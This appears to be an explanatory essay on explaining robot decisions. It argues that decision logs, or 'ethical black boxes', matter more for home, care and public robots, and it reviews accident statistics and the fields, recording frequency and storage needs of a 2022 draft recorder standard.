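# Explaining what robots do: why records of their decisions matter more outside factories and laboratories

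## What does it mean to explain a robot's decision?

Explaining a robot's decision means telling someone what caused the robot to act as it did. Engineers have always needed such explanations when they debug their own machines. People who did not build the robots and cannot read their software now have questions too, because robots clean, carry and deliver around them.

Suppose a home robot is carrying laundry across a living room. It stops, turns left, and knocks a cup off a side table with its elbow. The owner of the cup asks why.

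Like most mobile robots, this one runs a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A laser scanner near the floor measures the distance to whatever lies ahead, and a camera supplies images. Software uses these readings to estimate the situation and select an action. The motors carry out the action, which changes the situation and therefore the next readings. This happens many times a second, so "the decision" to turn is really a series of small decisions based on slightly different data. Suppose the scanner returned a distance of 28 centimetres, and the software had a rule to turn whenever anything came nearer than 30. The wheels turned, but nothing in the loop dealt with the elbow.

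"The elbow hit the cup" is a true answer to the owner's question, and it gives a physical cause. "The distance fell below the threshold" is also true, and gives a reason in the program. A third true answer is that the designers chose to mount the scanner at ankle height and leave the arm's reach out of the software. If the owner wants to know who will pay for the cup, the answer has to be a person or a company.

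Philosophers had already identified this ambiguity. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, takes up Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to be. Both questions apply to the robot's turn. Answering "what for?" doesn't require crediting the robot with wishes, because the answer refers to a goal in the software or to the purposes of the people who wrote it.

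Even within one sense of "why", a decision or event usually has several possible explanations. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) uses the example of a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris covered its camera, so the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50. The car was therefore speeding when it hit a bump its sensors had missed, and it left the road and hit the wall. Each of these events helped cause the crash. Miller's survey suggests that people rarely want the complete cause, and that they ask why one thing happened *rather than another*, even when they don't state the alternative. The owner of the cup may mean "why did it turn rather than wait?" or "why did it turn left rather than right?". The reading of 28 centimetres answers the first question but not the second, because it would have triggered a turn whether the robot went left or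 right.

The unspoken alternative is often what the person expected to see. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, found that people want explanations from a kitchen-cleaning robot when it surprises them. People preferred short explanations that gave the intention behind the confusing action and the relevant circumstances.

### Transparency, explainability and accountability

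People use these three words loosely and often interchangeably. The most workable definitions come from IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published in 2021. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which defines transparency as passing information from the system or its designers to someone with a stake in what the system does. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form that are meaningful to the recipient. Explainability, which the draft treats as a part of transparency, is the extent to which non-experts can access the system's internal state and decision-making processes.

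Sending a file of wheel speeds and distance readings to a maintenance engineer counts as transparency. If the manufacturer sends the same file to the owner of the cup, it meets neither definition, because he can't interpret the numbers. He would understand a soothing story about the robot protecting the cat, but the story would fail on honesty if no cat was involved. The definition also names the designers as a source, which matters because someone chose the height of the scanner, and the reason may not be recorded anywhere in the robot.

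Accountability is different because it holds between people. It exists when others can make a person or an organisation answer for what a robot did and face consequences. Winfield and colleagues write that "without adequate transparency, accountability is impossible". That is slightly too strong, at least for consequences, because a law could make manufacturers pay for every broken cup, whatever the cause. Such a law would not make anyone answer for the scanner's height, though, because somebody would first have to find out that the height mattered. More clearly, transparency does not guarantee accountability, since a robot might be transparent in every detail while nobody has the duty or the power to act on what the details show.

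### Before, during and after

An explanation can come before, during or after the action it explains. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) define these cases by comparing the time of the explanation, t_E, with the time of the event, t_X (t_E < t_X, t_E = t_X or t_E > t_X). They also distinguish the system that explains from the system whose behaviour needs explaining. In their example, Bob fails to get a coffee from a smart machine and gives up, and his smart-home app later notifies him that the machine was still being cleaned. The explanation reaches him in another place and from different software.

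What an explanation can be used for depends on when it is given. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) considers a self-driving car that is about to turn. If the car gives its reason beforehand, the person inside can take the wheel if, for instance, the image recognition has missed a pedestrian who is crossing. A spoken "obstacle ahead, turning left" might likewise have given the owner time to rescue the cup. After the action, an explanation can still help people repair the fault, learn what the robot will do next time, or decide who was to blame. This is the kind of explanation that accident investigators and startled owners need. Explanations given before or during an action can draw on the robot's live state, but afterwards the sensor readings have changed, so a later explanation depends on the records someone arranged to keep.

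### A record is evidence, and an explanation is an inference from it

A record, or log, is the stored, time-stamped data about what a robot sensed, decided and did. The best-known proposal for keeping one securely is the "ethical black box", modelled on the aircraft flight recorder. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written scenarios of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask the robots. The largest group, 21.4%, concerned details of execution, such as the temperature at which the robot cooked the food, which people could simply look up in a good log. Why-questions, such as "Why did you bump into the bed?", made up 9.8%, and 28% of these named an alternative that the robot had not taken. Looking up the log is not enough to answer those.

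In the cup example, the log might hold a distance of 0.28 metres, the entry "turn left", the wheel speeds, and a jump in the elbow motor's current half a second later. An investigator might conclude that the cat walked in front of the robot. This conclusion may be false even if every entry in the log is accurate, because a fault in the scanner could also have produced the 0.28. The investigator has made what philosophers call an inference to the best explanation. In the form that Miller sets out, a hypothesis is *probably* true if its truth would explain the data and no other hypothesis explains them as well. A camera image from the same moment might overturn the investigator's conclusion.

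A bigger log also cannot record what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, place the questions a person may ask a robot on Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", whose three rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns which things occur together, written P(y | x), the probability of y given that one observes x. Doing concerns what happens if one intervenes to set x, written P(y | do(x)). "Why did you do this instead of that?" belongs to imagining, written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed from x, given that in fact x′ happened and y′ followed. For the cup, that is the chance that it would have stayed on the table had the robot waited, given that the robot turned and the cup fell. Because the robot did not wait, somebody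 has to estimate that chance from a model of the robot and the room, and the model can be wrong.

The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* notes that data from the event data recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why. *A Survey of Explainable AI* recommends that the robot store an explanation with each decision, but Winfield and colleagues report that the people drafting IEEE 7001 disagreed about whether such explanations were desirable at all, since any interpretation the system generates can introduce its own bias or error. A stored explanation is itself a machine's inference, so an investigator still needs the raw readings to check it.

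Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people. They were writing about language-processing software, but the distinction applies equally to robots. "It turned to avoid the cat" is a plausible explanation, but it is unfaithful if the rule that made the robot turn fired on a faulty reading. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

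People can't tell just by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon do better at their task because they could use the highlights to recognize correct answers, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached them. So a robot's explanations may please people, or even help them, and still be unfaithful.

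Researchers disagree about how accurate an explanation must be. Leue and colleagues define an explanation as "provably correct" information that measurably adds to someone's understanding. They concede that a model of the surroundings can hardly ever be completely correct, so their standard looks out of reach for an accident in a living room, where many of the causes lie in the surroundings. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. This seems more practical, but it requires a way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers on language models have only indirect tests of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

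### Three kinds of controller

Whether a faithful explanation is to be had depends a good deal on the controller, the part of the software that selects actions.

In a *hand-written program*, engineers specify which conditions lead to which actions. A common form is the behaviour tree, a branching program that the robot runs repeatedly. On each run, a signal called a "tick" passes from the root down the branches. Condition nodes return success or failure. Action nodes issue a command and return success, failure or, while the command is under way, "running". Other nodes direct the tick. A sequence tries its branches from left to right and stops at the first that does not succeed, while a fallback stops at the first that does not fail. Because each tick starts from the root, the robot can switch to a very different part of the tree from one moment to the next (*A System for Fast, Resilient,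 and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, 2026). A decision here is the tick's arrival at one action node rather than another, and the reason is the set of conditions that sent it there. Both exist inside the system, so a recorder can store them. In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) save snapshots of the tree and the robot's state, then search for the change that would have altered the outcome. In their example, a robot leads a memory exercise, and a caregiver asks why it ended the task instead of repeating the sequence of symbols. It did so because the user's frustration level was 0.8; at 0.7 or lower, it would have repeated the sequence. This explanation is faithful to the program, but it doesn't show why somebody chose 0.7 or whether 0.8 was a fair measure of how the user felt.

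A *planner* starts from a goal and a model of what each available action requires and brings about, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Its decision is to include an action in the plan, usually because that action makes a later one possible. A robot fetches a key now, for example, so that it can open a door later. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to maintain supply at the evening peak, when the load would be too high to reconfigure anything. Someone looking only at the afternoon would have found the action baffling. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes the usual remedy, which is to trace a chain of causal links from the action to the goal. Fox and colleagues add that "because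 it got me closer to the goal" does not count as an answer, since it is true of nearly every action in a plan. To show why the planner passed over an alternative, they would force the alternative into the plan, let the planner continue from there, and compare the quality of the two plans. The reason for an action depends on the plan, the goal and the model of the world, so a log that keeps only the actions does not preserve it.

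A *learned model* is a neural network that engineers have trained on examples or by trial and error. Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in words and output robot movements, are the type now prominent in demonstrations of household robots. A learned model's decision is a set of numbers, the motor commands that the network computes from its inputs. Engineers can store the inputs, the outputs and the network itself, and with care could reproduce the whole calculation. But they will not find a line in it that reads "if the distance is below 30 centimetres, turn". Marfil and colleagues conclude that the reasons behind such behaviour are not accessible. Winfield and colleagues leave open whether a system is transparent if one can inspect all its parts and still not understand the behaviour that emerges from them. Engineers can have a complete record of a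 learned model and still have no explanation of what it did, and it is tempting to fill that gap with fluent text. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model with no access to a robot's logs and decision-making may make its answers up.

Many robots combine these designs. The one in the living room could have a behaviour tree for overall control, a planner for its route and a trained network to recognise objects. The tree's record might then accurately show that the robot turned because the condition "obstacle ahead" was met, but the owner would want to know why the network mistook a patch of sunlight for an obstacle.

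## Why does the need for records grow when robots leave factories and laboratories?

Winfield and Jirotka (2017) first proposed an ethical black box in a conference paper, *The case for an ethical black box*. They argued that investigators would need its data to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that this was an essential part of establishing who was responsible. They also thought the public was unlikely to trust robots without the transparency a recorder would bring.

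Some robot accidents can be investigated properly without an ethical black box. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) first investigated a robot-related death in 1984, at a die-casting machine. Layne (2023) recounts in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* that the worker had entered the robot's cell without shutting off the power and was struck by the arm. Investigators established this without the device. Winfield's (2017) claim in the blog post *The case for an Ethical Black Box* that proper investigation would be impossible without it was therefore too strong. In *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield (2019) changed the wording to "more or less impossible" and added that the law should require the device.

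The 2017 proposal applies wherever a robot works. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) later made the argument about place in *Robot Accident Investigation*, which contrasts two waves of robots. Factory arms, warehouse vehicles, bomb-disposal machines and Mars rovers do dull, dirty or dangerous jobs, mostly away from people. The newer robots work in homes, hospitals, shopping malls and streets, and the chapter calls all of them social robots, including self-driving cars. In its opening example, an elderly woman has a care robot that should call for help if she falls, but a neighbour finds her on the floor while the robot wanders about the flat. To learn why it raised no alarm, her family would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill, and the manufacturer might be unable to find out.

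The chapter gives five reasons for expecting more accidents with such robots:

1. Industrial robots work behind safety cages, whereas social robots work right beside people. The authors consider this the greatest risk.
2. Operators of industrial robots take training courses and follow strict safety rules. The users of a social robot may be children, or elderly or disabled people, with little more preparation than a dishwasher requires.
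3. Engineers arrange a factory around its robots. Homes and streets are messy and keep changing, and the people in them are unpredictable.
4. Social robots can do more kinds of harm. Besides injuring people, they can deceive them (a user may come to believe that the robot cares for her), invite too much trust, or violate their privacy and dignity.
5. Social robots take on roles such as supporting old people who live alone or helping the development of children with autism. These roles create ethical risks that robot designers and accident investigators have not had to deal with before.

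Closeness, lack of training and disorder all affect how often a robot will hurt someone. Considering a wider range of harms also raises the number of accidents, because it counts events that no factory would have recorded as accidents. The forecast of more accidents therefore depends partly on a broader definition of "accident". That definition may well be right for a care robot, but it makes comparison with factories less straightforward.

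The case for recording combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: accidents are more likely outside factories, they are harder to reconstruct there, and more people are owed an explanation. The five reasons mostly support the first claim, which has the weakest evidence.

### Which robots now work among people?

In 2020 the woman with the care robot was a thought experiment. Companies have since begun to sell humanoid robots for the home, and an American product-liability litigator listed several in a 2026 article on the legal-news site Mondaq. In late 2025 Figure AI placed its Figure 03 in homes for early testing. At about the same time Unitree began shipping its R1 for $4,900, and 1X Technologies began selling NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. Tesla planned to place its Optimus robots outside its own factories by late 2026. These prices and launch dates do not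 show how many of the robots are in daily use.

People also control some of these robots remotely part of the time. According to the same article, NEO does roughly 60–70% of its work by itself. An operator in California does the rest through a virtual-reality headset and can see into the buyer's home.

Companies run delivery robots on pavements. *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites field studies of commercial food-delivery robots in Europe, the United States and South Korea. When one company introduced them in Tallinn, passers-by had to help robots stuck in the snow, although these robots are usually portrayed as fully autonomous. Robotaxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Cleaning robots have reached public places too, at least in trials. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, tested one that picks up cigarette butts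 on a lawn in Munich and another that sweeps a pedestrian underpass at Ulm's main station.

### Do accidents become more likely?

Nobody has a good count of robot accidents even in factories, where robots have worked since the 1960s. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues compiled what they could find. They searched a database kept by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, for the word "robot". They added a NIOSH count of deaths, which Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) also reports, and a Finnish study of severe accidents.

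Three newer American studies use other records. Layne searched a national census of workplace deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) uses the severe-injury reports that OSHA collects. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examines insurance claims.

| Source | Where and when | Count |
|---|---|---|
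| OSHA database, searched by Winfield and colleagues | United States, from 1984 | 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal |
| NIOSH, in Occupational Health & Safety | United States, 1992–2015 | 61 deaths |
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths |
| Sanders and colleagues | United States, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents, 23 of them with mobile robots |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 injury claims |
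| Finnish study, in Winfield and colleagues | Finland, 1989–2006 | 25 severe accidents, 3 of them fatal |

Layne's count is a third lower than the earlier NIOSH figure, even though it covers two more years. The most likely reason is that the two counts used different search rules. Layne notes that "robot" has no unambiguous definition and that the official injury codes have no category for robots, so he searched the written descriptions for words such as "cobot" and "driverless" and then read each case. Since two counts of deaths can differ this much, counts of minor injuries such as bruises and cut fingers deserve even less confidence.

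Layne found no increase in recorded deaths in factories up to 2017, the year in which NIOSH forecast that deaths would increase as companies bought more robots. Between seven and nine people died in each period of five or six years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. In Ohio, claims fell by 51% over two decades. These figures count against the simplest version of the forecast, which Grieman (2022) gives in *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents*, that more robots will naturally mean more accidents.

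Winfield and colleagues make a different claim, that each social robot is more likely than each industrial robot to be involved in an accident. The factory figures don't refute this and may even support it. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards, which they note mainly address manufacturing, explain part of the decline in Ohio. If guards, rules and training made factory robots safer, a robot that works without them doesn't get that benefit.

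The Finnish study bears more directly on closeness. Only about five of its 25 accidents (20%) happened while the robot was running automatically and undisturbed. Many of the others happened while someone was dealing with a fault, and in most cases the robot made a movement that a worker inside its working area did not expect. Layne's cases look similar, with maintenance under way in at least 24 of the 41 deaths. So people get hurt mostly when they are not separated from the robot as they usually are. A kitchen has no such separation, and a robot there will seldom run undisturbed.

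The best objection to the claim about likelihood is that the Finnish workers had stepped into the reach of industrial machines. Factory robots are heavy and powerful, and they have killed people, whereas many social robots are light, slow or both. Pepper, the humanoid that Memmesheimer and colleagues tested in a public library, weighs 28 kilograms and stayed attached to its charging station throughout. Their litter-picking robot had a target speed of 0.3 metres per second, well below walking pace. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues could name only one accident with a robot of this general kind, apart from those with cars. A security robot in a shopping mall had collided with a toddler and bruised the child's leg.

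It seems quite possible that accidents become more frequent outside factories but less serious on average. However, this objection does not cover self-driving cars, which are both heavy and fast. It also assumes that robots harm people by hitting them. The care robot in the 2020 chapter never touched the woman on the floor, but it failed to call for help, and its weight had nothing to do with that failure.

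Settling the matter would require the number of accidents with social robots and the number of robots in use or, better, the hours they spend near people. Similar data exist for surgical robots. The 2020 chapter cites a survey of 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration collected between 2000 and 2013. The reports include 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, over a period in which surgeons performed more than 1.75 million robotic procedures. That is roughly eight reported deaths per 100,000 procedures, a rate that people can question and compare with the rate for surgery without robots.

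Winfield wrote in 2019 that there was "next to no data" for robots in homes and shops, and the newer studies do not fill the gap. All the American counts in the table cover people at work, so they omit shoppers, children and people alone in their homes. In Ohio, only 5.9% of the claims involved mobile robots, and the health-care and social-assistance sector had just 12 claims in 20 years. Service-sector claims rose from six in 2001 to eight in 2020, an increase that Suresh and colleagues highlight but that is not statistically significant. Most of the sector's claims came from temporary workers whom agencies had sent to factories.

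The claim that accidents become more likely is therefore a reasonable forecast that nobody has tested. The lack of data is not evidence for it, because social robots may be hurting hardly anyone, or hurting many people without anyone recording it. Winfield and colleagues knew of the toddler's bruise only because a national newspaper had reported it. This suggests that other cases go unreported, but one case cannot show how many.

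Recorders could help even before anyone is injured. Winfield argues that near misses deserve attention too, because there is good evidence from aviation that reporting them improves safety. A near miss produces no injury claim or death certificate, so the robot's own data may be the only record of it.

### Do accidents become harder to reconstruct?

A welding arm repeats the same movements on the same kind of part, so after an accident an investigator can often put a part back in the clamp and run the program again. The investigator can't recreate the accident in the living room from the cup example, because the cat has moved, the light has changed and the owner has cleared up the pieces.

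Webb, Jirotka and colleagues give a more general reason for this in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*. A social robot and the people near it respond to each other from moment to moment. Webb and colleagues therefore expect the recorded data to differ even between two staged accidents designed to be identical. This prediction comes from a theory of social interaction, and they offer no measurements to support it.

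Trials by Memmesheimer and colleagues provide some practical evidence. Over three years, they tested their library, park and underpass robots in increasingly realistic conditions, with four to seven experts watching each event. They scattered a counted number of cigarette butts and bottle caps, placed obstacles at set positions and photographed the ground before and after. Once the tests moved into public places, they could no longer control the weather, noise, network quality or number of visitors, only record them. They also did not systematically record each robot's software version, and the developers kept changing the software, so nobody can now reproduce the tests exactly. These gaps remained even though expert observers were present and knew in advance when the robot would run. An investigator of an accident in a shop would probably have much less information.

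Some harms outside factories may also happen at a distance from the robot. Memmesheimer and colleagues imagine a litter-collecting robot that picks up someone's medical supplies, or one that knocks over a charcoal grill and scatters the embers. The person who needs the medicine may discover the loss an hour later, when the robot is at the other end of the park. Unless the robot has kept an image of what it picked up, there may be no evidence connecting it to the loss.

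Finding useful witnesses is also difficult in public. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) describes encounters there as often very brief, with people who share the space but never meant to deal with a robot. Some are startled and dodge when it stops abruptly. If a pedestrian swerves around a halted robot and falls, other people present will have seen the fall but may not have seen the stop that led to it. A stranger who freed the robot from a snowdrift shortly before, and may have bent a sensor, will have left without giving a name. The witnesses in the 2020 chapter's story are invented but plausible. The woman remembers nothing after her fall, and the neighbour can't recall seeing the robot.

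Even in a factory, there may be no trained observer to see an accident. In the first robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979, the robot's arm struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the body for 30 minutes. Factory records can be poor as well. The descriptions in the Ohio claims are only one to three sentences long. In 55% of the claims, they don't show whether the robot was in a cage, and in a third it is unclear whether the power was on. Sanders and colleagues call for fuller and more structured accounts in OSHA's reports as well.

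Better forms may be an easy way to improve records. Layne could identify the type of robot in 10 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 20 of the 22 after that. From 2011, the national census gave its staff much more room for the description, which may be part of the reason for the improvement.

So the objection extends the case for recording to factories, and anyone who argues for recorders only in social robots has to explain why factory workers should do without them. Outside the factory, though, an investigator has less other evidence to go on. In a factory there is usually a machine bolted to the floor, a known task, a maintenance schedule and colleagues who know how the machine normally behaves. In a flat or on a pavement most of this is missing, and the robot's own data may be the only detailed record of the minute before the accident. This lack of other evidence is a better reason to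 put recorders in social robots than the forecast of more accidents, and it holds even if accidents turn out to be rare.

Remote operators further increase the need for records. If NEO drops a pan of hot water, investigators must establish whether the software or the person in California was moving the arm, which nobody in the kitchen could tell by looking. The litigator on Mondaq expects lawyers in such a case to demand the robot's decision logs, the sensor data from the time of the injury and the exact version of the AI model that was running. The model version also went unrecorded in the trials in Germany.

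### Are more people owed an answer?

After a factory accident, the injured worker, the employer, the insurer and the safety regulator all have reason to ask questions. Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2 transparency* lists the groups that need an autonomous system to be transparent. Most of them would also be involved after a factory accident: the bodies that certify the system as safe, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For disruptive technologies such as driverless cars, the list also includes wider society, which needs some transparency to have confidence in them.

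Outside the factory, most of the new people asking what a robot did and why have no agreement with anyone about it. The toddler in the mall did not work there, and a dinner guest has not signed the terms of use for the host's humanoid. Memmesheimer and colleagues observe that most of the safety standards available to them assume a healthy adult worker who has been told about the risks of the workplace. Some passers-by are too young or too frail to get out of the way. They have not been told about the risks either, so an explanation after the event may be the first thing anyone tells them about the robot.

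People injured by robots at home may also have trouble finding someone to ask. An injured worker in Ohio can file a claim with the state's compensation system, which covers more than 250,000 employers. When a home robot injures a dinner guest, a litigator writing on Mondaq lists several parties who might be responsible: the manufacturer of the hardware, the developer of the AI model, the company that assembled the parts, and the host, who may have given the robot an ambiguous order. In the litigator's view, no coherent US regulatory framework governs home humanoids.

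More people will almost certainly want an answer because of where the robots are. Law and contract determine whether anyone owes them one, and a recorder can't create that duty. If only the manufacturer can read the data, the dinner guest has to rely on its goodwill, like the family in the 2020 chapter.

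## What should a robot record, and how?

People can use a robot's data to answer questions only about what somebody decided beforehand to store. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Charisi, Dennis and colleagues noted that researchers still had to work out which data to record, how often, and over what period. Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues proposed some answers in their 2022 draft standard for the ethical black box.

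Winfield announced the standard as draft 0.1 in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) and invited comments. It is "open" because anyone may read it and build to it without paying. The draft covers only the data and their format, and it does not yet specify how strong the casing should be or how an investigator gets access to the contents.

### How the draft recorder works

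The recorder sits alongside the robot's controller and receives data from it but never sends any back. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield describes his first attempt at the software and says the recorder "cannot and must not interfere" with the robot. If it could, a fault in the recorder might cause an accident, and investigators would have to suspect their main source of evidence.

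This rule is a little harder to keep than it sounds. In the prototype Winfield tested a month later, described in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 3* (2021), the recorder sends a simulated robot a small packet once a second, and the robot replies with its data. The packet contains no instruction to move, but replying still takes the robot some effort. Winfield expected a built-in recorder to work differently, for instance by reading memory where the controller already keeps its sensor readings, commands and decisions. That would come closer to a true one-way flow.

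The draft defines three types of record:

- A *meta data* record (MD) identifies the robot. It also has a field labelled "Resp", apparently for whoever is responsible for the robot.
- A *"data data"* record (DD) describes the contents of the store: how many robot records it holds, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the position where the next one will go.
- A *robot data* record (RD) holds what the robot sensed, did and decided at one moment. Nearly all the records are of this type.

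The position in the "data data" record matters because the store has a fixed size. If it has room for five robot records, the recorder writes the sixth over the first, the seventh over the second, and so on, so it always holds the latest five. If the robot keeps working after an accident, new records will therefore overwrite the evidence unless someone first stops the recorder or copies its contents.

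Each robot record consists of short labelled fields. These are the main ones:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| botT | The time on the robot's own clock, in case it differs from the recorder's |
| actD, actV | The position the software demanded of a motor, and the position the motor actually reached |
| irSe, tchS, accV | Readings from infrared sensors, touch sensors and accelerometers |
| camF, micI | A still image from a camera, and a sound clip from a microphone |
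| txtC, txtR | A command that someone typed or spoke to the robot, and the robot's reply |
| decC | A code for the robot's decision, with a reason in words |
| chkS | A checksum, which helps to detect damage to the record |

Storing both the demanded and the actual position is a good idea. If a robot's arm hits a shelf, the two numbers help show whether the command was wrong or the motor failed to carry out a correct one. But apart from the record's header, the draft standard requires only the robot's clock time and the checksum. The other 16 fields are optional, so a manufacturer could comply and store almost nothing useful.

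### A robot avoids an obstacle

The draft includes an example record from a small robot with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. It is dated 20 April 2022 at 16:40:20. The wheels are at −175.54 and 102.09 degrees. Six sensors read 0.05, while sensor 6 reads 0.23 and sensor 7 reads 0.15. The decision field contains the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected". The record also lists the robot's WiFi connection as good.

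A comment next to the decision explains that the robot was "turning left to avoid obstacle on right", but the comment is only for readers of the draft. For the decision, the robot would store only "0020" and "obstacle detected". The draft leaves the meaning of the codes to the manufacturer or operator, so an investigator would need their list to learn that 0020 means a left turn. The investigator would also need a diagram of the robot to learn where sensors 6 and 7 are. The wheel angles don't help much either, because one pair of angles doesn't show which way the wheels were turning. The next record is needed for that, and if the angle starts again after each full turn, even two records don't show how many turns the wheels made in between.

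Robohub had published a more informative version the year before. In Winfield's sketch, a robot could record a decision as [2, 40, "avoid obstacle right"], where 2 means "turn left" and 40 is the angle in degrees. The draft has no separate field for the angle.

The draft's examples also contain some errors. The obstacle record lacks the robot's clock time, one of the few things the draft requires. A "data data" record dated 20 April gives the date of the newest robot record as 1 May, eleven days later. In a sample log, somebody tells the robot to halt at 27.1 seconds past 8:40, and the command to run again has the same time, although it appears between entries from 38 and 40 seconds past. These are presumably typing errors, forgivable in a first draft, but an investigator who found a "Run" command eleven seconds out of place in a real log could not easily tell a clock fault from a software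 error or a forgery. Such a standard needs a program that checks whether records conform to it, which would have caught all three errors.

### How often should a robot record?

The draft suggests that the recorder might store motor positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds by default, and camera images every 10 seconds or less often if the robot moves slowly. At 1 metre per second, a slow walk, a robot travels 2 metres between motor records and 10 metres between images. Even the slow litter-picking robot from the Munich trial would cover 60 centimetres between motor records.

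That is too coarse for the cup in the living room. The turn and the knock came half a second apart, so both could easily fall between two records, one showing the robot driving straight and the next showing it facing left. If an event lasts *d* seconds and the recorder takes a reading every *T* seconds, with *d* shorter than *T*, the chance that a reading falls within the event is *d*/*T*. A knock that lasts a tenth of a second therefore has a 5% chance of appearing in a log with 2-second intervals.

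Limited storage is no reason to leave such a long interval between records of motors and simple sensors. The obstacle record is about 260 characters long, so writing one every 2 seconds (43,200 a day) takes about 11 megabytes a day. Writing ten a second would take about 225 megabytes a day, and a robot travelling at 1 metre per second would move only 10 centimetres between records. A cheap memory card could hold months of such data.

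Images take up far more room. The sample log in the draft has a camera image of 307,200 bytes, and one of these every 10 seconds makes 8,640 a day:

8,640 × 307,200 bytes = 2,654,208,000 bytes, or about 2.65 gigabytes.

A 64-gigabyte card would be full after 24 days. The images could take less space than this assumes, because 307,200 is exactly 640 × 480, the number of pixels in a small image, and a compressed image usually needs less than one byte per pixel. They could also take more, because the draft specifies that the recorder writes each image as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for every byte. The same images would then take 5.3 gigabytes a day and fill the card in 12 days.

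Ten images a second would require 265 gigabytes a day at the original size, so no small recorder could keep them for long. But it could keep the last ten minutes, about 1.8 gigabytes, along with a much sparser set of older images. A sudden jolt or other alarm could then trigger the recorder to save those ten minutes permanently. This would work well for the elbow and the cup, but not for the care robot that raised no alarm or the litter robot that takes someone's medicine, since nothing jolts either robot. The sparse older images matter most in those cases, which makes the draft's slow schedule more reasonable than it first looks.

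### The decision and the operator

Oddly, the decision field is optional in a device meant to explain accidents, and even a recorder that stores decisions may leave the reason blank.

The log in Winfield's 2021 demonstration leaves out the robot's decisions. The simulated robot follows a black line until a potted plant blocks it, then follows the edge of the plant. According to Robohub's account, each record contains 16 numbers: the robot's clock, the positions of two wheels, two motor commands, and the readings of three line sensors and eight infrared sensors. None of them indicates which of its two behaviours the robot is using. A viewer can work this out from the changing sensor values because there are only two behaviours and the obstacle is in plain sight, but would have to guess with a household robot that has dozens of behaviours.

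For robots with hand-written programs, storing the decision takes little space. The conditions and chosen action of a behaviour tree fit into a few dozen characters. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* lists the ability to analyse a run afterwards among the qualities that robot behaviour software should have, and calls for logging the state of the behaviour and the controller's variables as well as the sensor data. The standard could require the reason for a decision wherever the software has one. This would address one argument for keeping the field optional, which is that a robot run by a neural network may have no reason in words to store.

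*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes three measures of whether independent investigators can reconstruct a robot's decisions from its log: evidence traceability, decision reconstructability and temporal continuity. In its example, a warehouse robot stops without warning, a worker collides with it, and investigators cannot find out why it stopped. A log can score badly on these measures even if every number in it is accurate. The draft standard has no equivalent measures and would benefit from them, because a list of permitted fields does not guarantee a usable log.

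The draft also lacks a dedicated field for whether a remote operator was in control. The text field records typed or spoken commands such as "Halt", but a person steering the robot's arm through a virtual-reality headset issues no such command. The log would contain the demanded motor positions, but these look the same whether they came from the software or a remote operator. Manufacturers could put the information in the field that the draft reserves for their own use, but each would do it differently, and an investigator would again need each manufacturer's help.

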